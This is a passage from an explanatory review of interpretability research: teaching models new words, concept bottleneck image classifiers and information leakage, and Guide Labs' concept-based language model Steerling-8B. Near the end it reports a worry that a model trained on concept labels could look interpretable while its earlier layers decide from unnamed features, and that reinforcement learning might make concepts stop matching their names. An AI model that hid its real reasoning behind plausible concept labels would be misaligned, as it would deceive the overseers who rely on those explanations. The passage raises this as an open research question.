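5. They replaced the invented word in the request with this description and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

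The fourth step is surprising because the training examples never described the word. For example, after learning a word for deliberately wrong answers, the model described such answers as lacking complete, coherent or meaningful content.

The score shows how far a word or description moves the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{ordinary}}{\text{training examples} - \text{ordinary}}$$

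Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. An average of 15.8 would score (15.8 − 42.9)/(1.2 − 42.9), or 65%.

| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
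| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers, and the descriptions usually did almost as well. Single synonyms mostly failed.

A high score doesn't prove that a description is accurate, though. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, so it made the model even more wrong than the examples did. Among other things, it told the model to reply with a random word or string of characters, which would produce wrong answers whatever the invented word meant. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description has the right effect, but a person who wants to understand the word needs the description to have that effect because it captures the word's meaning.

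Some of the synonyms are odder, such as "lack", which Gemma suggested for one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, as described in the worked example. The same request cut the median answer of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but seem unrelated in meaning to people. Both models come from Google, so shared training could explain why the word works on both. Even so, this is a small example of two models converging on a meaning that isn't human. Studies that measure only agreement between models would count it as evidence for convergence.

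Nearly all the properties in these tests were ordinary human concepts that the researchers had picked in advance. The experiments therefore show that a new word can be used to teach a model a concept, but they hardly test whether a new word can express an alien concept the model already has. The closest they came was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that people can define but not easily recognise. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word let people ask for the property but didn't tell them what makes an answer probable.

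### When prediction outruns understanding

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) considers what happens if nobody can extract the concept a network has learned. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Researchers use its name for networks that succeed through accidental features, such as the snow behind wolves in photographs. Boge, a philosopher of science, worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds through a real and general feature of the data that no researcher has a concept for. Scientists would then have excellent predictions without knowing why they were right.

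Boge thinks that networks develop proxies rather than alien concepts in the full sense. A proxy is a part of the network that functions like a concept within one task but fails outside it. If a little make-up got a wanted criminal past a police officer, nobody would conclude that the officer had alien concepts, and Boge thinks the same applies to networks that a little noise can fool. Proxies are still enough to make a network hard to understand, and may make it harder to understand than real alien concepts would, because a system with real concepts could presumably explain them.

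His examples from physics show why extraction is difficult. In a 2020 study, a network called SciNet learned to predict the motion of a pendulum after compressing the data into three neurons. One neuron came to track the pendulum's damping, another its spring constant, and the third was barely active. In a 2018 study of simulated particle collisions, a trained network did no better than guessing once physicists removed the information about a particle's mass from the data. It had been relying on the mass without being given it directly. In both cases the networks found human concepts by themselves, which supports convergence. But the researchers could recognise those concepts only because they already knew which quantity to plot or remove. If a network relied on many unfamiliar quantities at once, as a replacement for quantum mechanics might, they wouldn't know which ones to plot or remove.

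The AlphaZero study has since weakened this argument a little, because its search didn't need a list of known quantities. The neologism experiments weaken another part of it. Boge, who had the language models of 2022 in mind, doubted that networks could usefully explain themselves, but Gemma could often describe a word it had learned only from examples. Neither result comes from science, however. Chess has exact rules, a program that can supply unlimited worked examples, and grandmasters to learn from them, while a biologist faced with an unexplained pattern in protein data has no equivalent experts to call on.

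## Image classifiers that must predict through named concepts

Probes, dictionaries and invented words are ways to understand a network that has already been trained. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training, and the network must make its prediction from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name, although simpler versions for recognising faces and animals date from 2009. The main difficulty is that the values for the named concepts can also carry other information, so the layer that holds them may not match human concepts, even though the design seems to guarantee it.

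### From pixels to concepts to a label

The model has two parts. An encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into estimates of $k$ concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and a predictor $f$ turns those estimates into a label. To convert an existing network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to $k$ neurons and train each neuron to match one concept. Every training image therefore needs a label $y$ and a true value $c_j$ for each concept, and each kind of annotation has its own loss:

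$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

The first loss penalises wrong labels and the second penalises wrong concepts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independently.** The encoder learns to estimate the concepts, and the predictor learns from the true concept values.
- **In sequence.** The encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's estimates, so it can adapt to their errors.
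- **Jointly.** Both parts learn at once, so the concept estimates can also shift in ways that improve the label.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The X-ray models predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Birds: wrong species | X-rays: typical error in grade |
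|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate than the standard network on birds and no less accurate on X-rays, where the sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the training data. Training on the concepts also made them much easier to find. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% when Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read the same concepts from the standard network.

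### Correcting a concept

Because the label depends only on the concept values, a person can change one and see what happens to the prediction. Suppose a model decides whether a bird is a robin from concept A, "red breast", and concept B, "hooked beak":

$$\text{score} = 2A - 3B + 0.5$$

A positive score means "robin". The encoder estimates both concepts at 0.9, so the score is $1.8 - 2.7 + 0.5 = -0.4$, and the answer is no. A person looking at the photograph sees that the beak is straight and sets B to 0. The score becomes $1.8 - 0 + 0.5 = 2.3$, and the answer changes to yes. A person who can recognize a hooked beak can make this correction without knowing what a robin looks like.

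Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions by replacing the model's concept estimates with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models benefited most, since their predictors had learned from true values. A joint model with a very low $\lambda$ became slightly worse when corrected, which suggests that its concept values no longer quite matched their names.

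In these models, correcting the wings leaves the estimate for the throat unchanged, even though birds with black wings often have black throats. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, addresses this by having the model learn hidden groups of images with similar concepts. Suppose there are two equally common groups. In one, each part of the bird is black with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. The probability of a black throat starts at 0.5. If a person confirms that the wings are black, the probability that the bird belongs to the first group rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat becomes

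$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

After five corrections per photograph, this model identified 96.9% of birds. An earlier model that also linked the concepts reached 87.5%, and one that treated them as independent reached 76.8%.

Real users would probably gain less. The bird data give every member of a species the same concept values, decided by majority vote, so a few true values greatly narrow down the species. The simulated corrections are also always right.

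### When the list is too short

A bottleneck model can't use a concept that nobody listed. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of classifying reptiles without the concept "scales". A list is complete if the image adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Real concept lists rarely meet this condition. An independently trained bottleneck with only 22 bird concepts correctly identified 47.6% of birds.

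A missing concept can also make the listed ones seem inconsistent. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat. The traveller tracks distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects one to rise as the other falls. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The contradiction disappears once the traveller learns about depth. Parisini and colleagues look for such contradictions between a bottleneck's concepts and features that a sparse autoencoder finds without labels. In simulations, their measure distinguished a round world from a flat one only when it gave more weight to directions that affected the prediction. The measure could help researchers notice that a list of concepts is incomplete, but they would still have to work out what is missing.

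Longer lists of concepts cost more to label. The bird collection has 11,788 photographs, each labeled for 112 concepts, which makes about 1.3 million labels. In medicine, doctors may have to do the labeling.

### Information in the decimals

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information other than the concept. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the encoder gives one species 0.91 for "black wings" and the other 0.97. The predictor can tell them apart with

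$$\text{score} = 100\,\hat{c} - 94$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the estimate and a positive score means the second species.

| | True concept | Estimate | Score | Score after a person confirms "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First species | 1 | 0.91 | −3 | 6 |
| Second species | 1 | 0.97 | 3 | 6 |

The concept estimates are perfect by the usual standard, since both round to 1, and the species predictions are perfect too. But both species have black wings, so "it has black wings" is a false explanation of how the model tells them apart. Confirming that a bird has black wings makes the model misclassify every bird of the first species.

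Joint training encourages leakage, because the label loss rewards the difference between concept values of 0.91 and 0.97 while the concept loss hardly penalises it. Leakage can also occur without joint training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes data in which the true concept doesn't help predict the label but its estimated value does, because the estimate keeps some of the input's structure.

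*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the uncertainty about the label that the estimates remove after the true concepts have done their part:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the two species are equally common, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species and the estimate removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit. With many continuous values, researchers can only approximate this quantity. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their leakage estimates depended on the type of classifier they used to make them, and they tested their measure mainly on artificial data.

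Another test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), begins with the concepts least related to the label. A predictor given only these should do badly. If it does better with the model's estimates than with the true values, the estimates must contain extra information. The test adds concepts one at a time and averages the gap between the two results. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 studies, found that researchers still have no standard test.

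*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concepts in VLG-CBM with random words. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and labels it only on images of those classes. With only one or two random words per prediction, the model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network, because the words were simply new names for the bird species. Labelling each concept on all the images instead sharply reduced accuracy for both random and real concepts.

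### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to allow only hard values, 0 or 1. Both black-winged species then get a 1, and the decimals disappear. This also removes the difference between an estimate of 0.51 and one of 0.99, which is legitimate information about the encoder's confidence. In Park's comparison, hard values lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. They don't fix an incomplete list of concepts, and they remove the extra information in the decimals that a model might have used to make up for the missing ones.

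The opposite approach adds unnamed channels for whatever the list leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga put 500 of them beside the 22 bird concepts, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 73.3%, while the concept estimates stayed about as good. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a channel may also represent the named concepts, so that correcting the named value no longer has a clean effect. Some models with extra capacity did indeed stop improving when corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga restored the effect by adding a third loss,

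$$L_{\text{int}} = L_Y\big(f(c,\, r(x)),\, y\big)$$

where $c$ are the true concept values and $r(x)$ the unnamed channels. This trains the predictor to use correct concepts when it has them and to take only the remaining information from $r(x)$.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls the result benign leakage and argues that an accurate model with a partial explanation is better than an inaccurate one whose explanation is no more complete. For each species, the lists of the five largest weights in the models with and without unnamed channels had 4.3 entries in common, on average. The lists from two training runs of the model without unnamed channels had 4.5 in common.

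This is good evidence that the two models use the named concepts in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about the other 500 channels, whose smaller weights can add up. The 22 names also don't explain the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy. Any alien representations could end up in the unnamed channels.

### Other sources of concepts

Most later models keep the same basic design and change where the concepts come from. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, express many of them in one formula, in which each concept is a direction in a layer's activations and a linear classifier predicts the label from the concept values. The original models learn these directions from labelled concepts. Others get them elsewhere:

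- Label-free models ask a language model to propose the concepts and use CLIP to judge how well each one fits an image. This avoids human labelling, but the labels are only as reliable as CLIP. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found proposals such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show.
- Post-hoc models add the bottleneck to a network that someone has already trained. They take the directions from a bank of concepts, which requires example images of each concept but not labels for the whole training set.
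- Other models let a sparse autoencoder find the directions and name them afterwards. Rao and colleagues' *Discover-then-Name* (2024) does this with CLIP's activations, choosing names from a large vocabulary. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a multimodal model write the names, then discards concepts that a language model scores poorly, for example because they describe the background.

De Santis and colleagues, in work at MIT, take the concepts from the very classifier they want to explain. They reason that a list written in advance may omit what the task requires, whereas a trained classifier must already have learned it. Their method has four steps:

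1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and remove entries that are hardly ever active.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate an entry and ten that don't, and ask for a short name that isn't the name of a class.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether each named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
4. Train a new concept layer on these marks, followed by a linear classifier that relies on few concepts.

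At the prices the team paid, naming and marking 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost about $420.

MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, which reported the method in March 2026, describes a limit of five concepts per prediction. More precisely, the five largest contributions make up 95% of the total on average, so some predictions use more. The table compares accuracy at that level:

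| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| MIT method | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept labelled on all images | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| *Discover-then-Name*, best version | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The MIT method is clearly the best of the bottleneck models, though *Discover-then-Name* had to use CLIP rather than the classifier the others used. The MIT method is still 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier. Allowing more concepts per prediction narrows the gap, but with ten or more on bird images, real concepts did little better than random words, so the extra accuracy there is probably leakage.

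The autoencoder's omissions, GPT-4.1's labelling errors and the limit on concepts must all contribute to the gap, so the part of the classifier that has no human name can't account for all of it. The third step can also hide alien features. De Santis and colleagues retrain the concept layer because a name is a guess about what an autoencoder entry represents. If GPT-4.1 gives a familiar description to an entry that has no human name, the new layer learns that description instead of what the entry represents.

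The explanations can still be useful. The model misdiagnosed one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

### When a name fits its variable

A neuron labelled "black wings" may not represent black wings. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a concept as a set of descriptions $T$ paired with a set of objects $M$. $T$ contains exactly the descriptions that are true of every object in $M$, and $M$ contains exactly the objects that fit every description in $T$. A translation of a concept is sound only if it preserves this pairing. "Red" can be translated into Latin as *rubrum*, which applies to the same things, but not as *unum*, which means "one". A red numeral 1 fits both words, so a test with only that object would accept the wrong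 translation.

They use this to define when a person can interpret a model. Let $m$ be the model's rule, $h$ the person's reasoning and $\tau$ the translation from the model's variables into human terms. Then, for every input,

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

A person who translates the model's variables and reasons from the translations should reach the same answer as the model. The leaking bird classifier fails this test because both birds translate to "black wings: yes", so the person has to give them the same answer, but the model gives them different ones.

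*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not enough, since a person could do so without understanding how the model works inside. The model's variables must also mean what the human words mean, a separate condition the paper calls concept-closure invariance, and the model must have a form the person can reason about.

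A bottleneck makes the predictor practical to check. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, so a person could in principle compare the predictor's answer with their own for each one. The encoder is much harder to check, because there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a systematic way to tell whether an encoder has learned its concepts as intended or through accidental correlations.

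Koh and colleagues ran a partial test by pasting the birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, and in testing they shuffled the backgrounds. The joint bottleneck model misidentified 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for the standard network. Several species share each concept, so the bottleneck model had seen each concept against several backgrounds, which made the background a less reliable clue. But its concept error rate was about 7%, roughly twice that of the models trained and tested on the original photographs, so some of its estimates of wings and beaks probably depended on the background.

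## Language models with human concepts built in

Koh and colleagues' bird classifier used 112 concepts to choose among 200 species. A language model has to continue text about any subject, choosing each token from about 100,000, and no list of a few hundred concepts covers every subject. Each choice also depends on many concepts at once. The word that completes "The court dismissed the ..." depends on the grammar of the sentence, its legal subject, its formal tone and whatever the text has already said about the case.

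Early concept-bottleneck language models took on narrower tasks. CB-LLM (2025) used concept lists for particular jobs, such as sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology. Its designers also gave it an unnamed channel for other information and trained that channel not to repeat the named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, describes these side channels as trading some fidelity for capability.

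Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a much larger attempt, with 8 billion parameters, and covers general text. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the company built and tested the model.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

The bird photographs needed about 1.3 million labels. Labelling enough text to train a language model takes vastly more, so the team had other models do it:

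1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong together. Mistral graded how coherent each cluster was, and the team discarded about 17,000.
3. Mistral named the remaining clusters. The team merged near-duplicates and ended up with 33,732 concepts, mostly topics but also tones of writing and references to groups of people.
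4. They trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the tagged passages and used it to label about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final labels fit loosely. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present, Mistral gave the original tags an average of 3.62 and the smaller model's labels 2.94. The team counts a 2 as a success, although the grading instructions describe it as a weak or tangential connection. Human raters who checked small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

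### Splitting the score of one word

Steerling's main network has 32 layers. For each position in the text it ends with a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. An ordinary language model would go straight from $h$ to a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is the sum of the learned directions $K_i$ for the known concepts in the library, each weighted by a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains (it is unrelated to the residual stream). In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position.

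The score of a token $y$ is the dot product of $h$ with a fixed list of weights $W_y$, so it splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose "appeal" is a candidate for the sentence about the court:

| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution to "appeal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: court proceedings | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
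| An unknown concept | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | −0.6 |
| Total score | | | 3.6 |

Setting "court proceedings" to zero lowers the score from 3.6 to 0.9 if the residual stays the same. If the model recalculated the residual, the residual would grow by the missing 2.7 and the score would still be 3.6.

The sum is exact, but whether the split means anything depends on what training does to the parts. Anyone could take an existing language model, pick 33,732 random directions, give them human names and call the rest a residual, and the parts would still add up exactly.

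### What the training rewards

Steerling learns from four losses with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{indep}}$$

The first rewards predicting text. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling is a diffusion model that learns to fill in hidden tokens. It writes by filling in blocks of 64 tokens.

The concept loss rewards detecting the right known concepts. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so the model combines its estimates for the separate tokens:

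$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

One confident detection is enough to make the combined probability high. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for three tokens give a combined probability of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \approx 0.93$.

The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ trains the unknown concepts to account for what the known ones leave out, which keeps the residual small. The independence loss $L_{\text{indep}}$ penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't include an unlabelled copy of a known one such as "court proceedings". During pretraining, these two losses adjust only the component that computes the unknown concepts, not the 32 layers that compute $h$.

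The team also switched off the residual at random during training, so that the model could not depend on it completely. For much of pretraining, they replaced the model's own concept values with the labels about half the time, to limit leakage. In a test on a smaller model, phasing out the labels early left its text predictions as good as before but made the known concepts match their names much less well, which suggests that the text loss alone doesn't maintain the match. Steerling used only its own values for the last 150 billion of its 1.35 trillion training tokens, but its concepts continued to match their names.

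### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times more computing power. The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-tuned model, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
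| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% below them, close to the 10% its developers report. After instruction tuning, Steerling is 26% below the average. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The comparison shows that a model with built-in concepts can be useful, but it doesn't show how much building them in reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data, design and amount of training.

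Measuring the cost requires twins that differ only in the concept module. The team trained such pairs at a range of sizes, both for diffusion models and for ordinary next-token models. They then fitted the best loss $L^*$ achievable with computing power $C$:

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

For next-token models, $\alpha$ was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. The developers describe the result as a small, fixed offset across three orders of magnitude of computing power.

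That description needs qualifying in two ways. The runs with concepts in the fitted range differ by a factor of only about 31, and the range reaches three orders of magnitude only if Steerling is included, a single run with no reported twin. The gap between the two curves also isn't fixed, because their exponents differ. It shrinks with scale, which Madsen and colleagues plausibly attribute to the concept module making up 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of Steerling, putting the smallest models at a disadvantage. The runs are therefore decent evidence that the gap does not grow within this range. The team also extrapolated from the small runs with a more flexible formula, which gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

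The performance loss also depends on how strictly the model has to use its concepts. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version with no residual in the sum and reported that models with and without concepts had almost identical benchmark results during training. But when the team later removed the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues considered this drop too large and kept the residual. It isn't clear why the two results differ, but the small loss that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling's design is for a model that can still bypass its concepts.

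### Measures that improve with scale

The more surprising claim is that larger models become easier to interpret. The team used four measures, and all four improved with computing power in both families of small models. Steerling's own values were:

| Measure | Better if | After pretraining | After further training on better data | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
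| Independence loss | lower | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of score from concepts | higher | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concept and name, 1 to 5 | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model detects concepts, because the loss is averaged over all 33,732 concepts and almost all of them are absent from any given passage. Suppose a passage has about eight concepts, roughly the average in the team's test of the labelling model. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, gives better evidence, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in new text. The labels in such tests come from the automatic system, so a high score means agreement with that system, including its mistakes.

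In the 2025 experiments on small models, Ismail and colleagues found that independence improved with size but concept detection stayed flat. Steerling's independence loss was less steady than that trend suggests. It rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, fell after a change to the training, and nearly doubled during instruction tuning, so the known and unknown concepts overlap more in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model.

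### How much passes through human concepts

The share of the score from concepts, 87.6% in the base model, comes closest to measuring how much of Steerling's output people could follow. The formula is

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

The published average of 87.6% counts known and unknown concepts together. In the example of "appeal", the known concepts contribute 3.0, the unknown concept 1.2 and the residual −0.6, so the share is 4.2/4.8, or 87.5%. If the known concepts instead contributed 0.2 and the unknown ones 4.0, the share would still be 87.5%, though human concepts would account for only 4% of the total. Madsen and colleagues report no separate figure for the known concepts, so anywhere from 0% to 87.6% of Steerling's scores could come from them.

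The formula also applies to one token at a time, whereas the model's choice depends on differences between tokens. Suppose the concepts add 4.2 to both "appeal" and "claim", and the residual adds −0.6 to "appeal" and 0.4 to "claim". "Claim" scores higher entirely because of the residual, even though the concepts supply most of both scores.

Guide Labs' announcement includes a test that avoids this problem. Removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so on those tasks most of the model's performance comes from the human and unknown concepts together. Removing the unknown concepts too would show how well the model performs with the human concepts alone.

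Some unknown concepts match familiar human ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examined the tokens that each unknown concept promotes most and found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for garbled characters left by faulty text encoding. A coherence score calculated from the model's own numbers was mostly 0.20 to 0.30 for unknown concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. When a language model graded the tokens and names, it rated the two groups about equally crisp. This method can find concepts that lack a label in the library, but it relies on recognising a theme, so an unknown concept that slightly raised the probability of hundreds of apparently unrelated words would look like noise even if it represented something coherent.

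### Checking the names

The team used a similar method to measure how well a known concept matches its name. They listed the tokens that the concept's direction favours most, and Mistral rated how well those tokens fitted the name. The average rating was 3.77, which is closer to "mostly" than to "partially" representing the concept. But the rating covers only the concept's effect on the output. A direction that favours "judge", "plaintiff" and "appeal" would get a high score even if the model also activated it on text about tennis courts.

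Mistral also wrote the tags, named the clusters and graded the labels. If it tends to find themes where people wouldn't, the same error would affect both the labels and their grades. The team therefore ran a two-stage study with people.

In the first stage, nine people saw lists of words for 100 concepts, without the names. The words were those with the highest lift, meaning that they were much more frequent in passages labelled with concept $c$ than in text generally:

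$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

The participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were borderline in 27% and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. They also wrote their own names for the concepts.

In the second stage, eight people rated how well names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from related concepts scored clearly lower, at 2.72 and 2.08, so the raters were not approving every plausible name.

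This is good evidence that Mistral can name a word list at least as well as a person can. It is weaker evidence about the library, since nearly half of the first-stage responses were that the words had no clear concept. It is not evidence about Steerling's internal representations, because the words came from the labelled training text, not from the model. One could test the model itself by adapting Zimmermann and colleagues' task, using passages instead of images and the concept's name as the clue.

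### Turning a concept up

A concept also has to do something in the model, and the team tested this by adding a concept's direction to the activations while Steerling wrote. Mistral scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for quality. These are the averages over 72 concepts, with a combined score that punishes doing badly on either:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
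|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, direction added | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, direction added | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the pretrained model, adding the direction brought out the concept more strongly than asking for it but made the writing worse. For roughly a third of the concepts, the concept module did not respond to the direction at any strength. The team then trained the model to respond to added directions and to favour words associated with the concept. This raised the combined score, but only to the level a plain request had reached before the training.

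The later result is useful for controlling the model but less informative about how the model normally works. Training made the model produce legal words when someone adds the "court proceedings" direction, but the model may still produce them for other reasons when no one adds it.

### Before the concept layer

The concept module comes after all 32 layers, so the model has done nearly all of its computation by the time it splits $h$ into concepts. Suppose it completes "17 × 24 =" with 408. The split might attribute this answer to the known concepts "multiplication" and "whole numbers", but these favour 406 about as much. The preference for 408 must then come from the unknown concepts, the residual or small differences in how the known directions affect each number. None of these would show how the earlier layers calculated the product, and those layers could have used features that no person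 would recognise. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

In *simulus shortform*, the LessWrong user simulus responded to the February release by asking whether training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, because each one's contribution is part of the score. The worry is more serious for the earlier layers, which could compute a decision from unnamed features and then activate the familiar concepts that usually go with it. The concept loss would be just as low.

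Guide Labs, which developed Steerling, made all the measurements of it described here. The weights are public, so outsiders can test the finished model. But the company left the training code out of its first software package, which makes the comparisons between twin models harder to repeat.

Extending the results to the leading models, which are far larger, is riskier still. The small runs did not reveal one problem in Steerling's training. A schedule that gradually hid more of the text looked slightly better in a small test. In the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the team changed the schedule. Steerling's training also ended with imitating good answers, while leading developers go on to use reinforcement learning, which rewards results. That might make a model more likely to use its concepts for something other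 than what their names describe.

The tightest limit may be the library, because its concepts are those that a mid-sized language model could name in existing text. If a much more capable model developed the equivalent of AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans, it would have to represent them through the unknown concepts, the residual, or known concepts whose names no longer fit. If it used the unknown concepts, the share of the score that comes from concepts could keep rising while the part that people understand shrank.

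## Encouraging simpler structure without prescribing concepts

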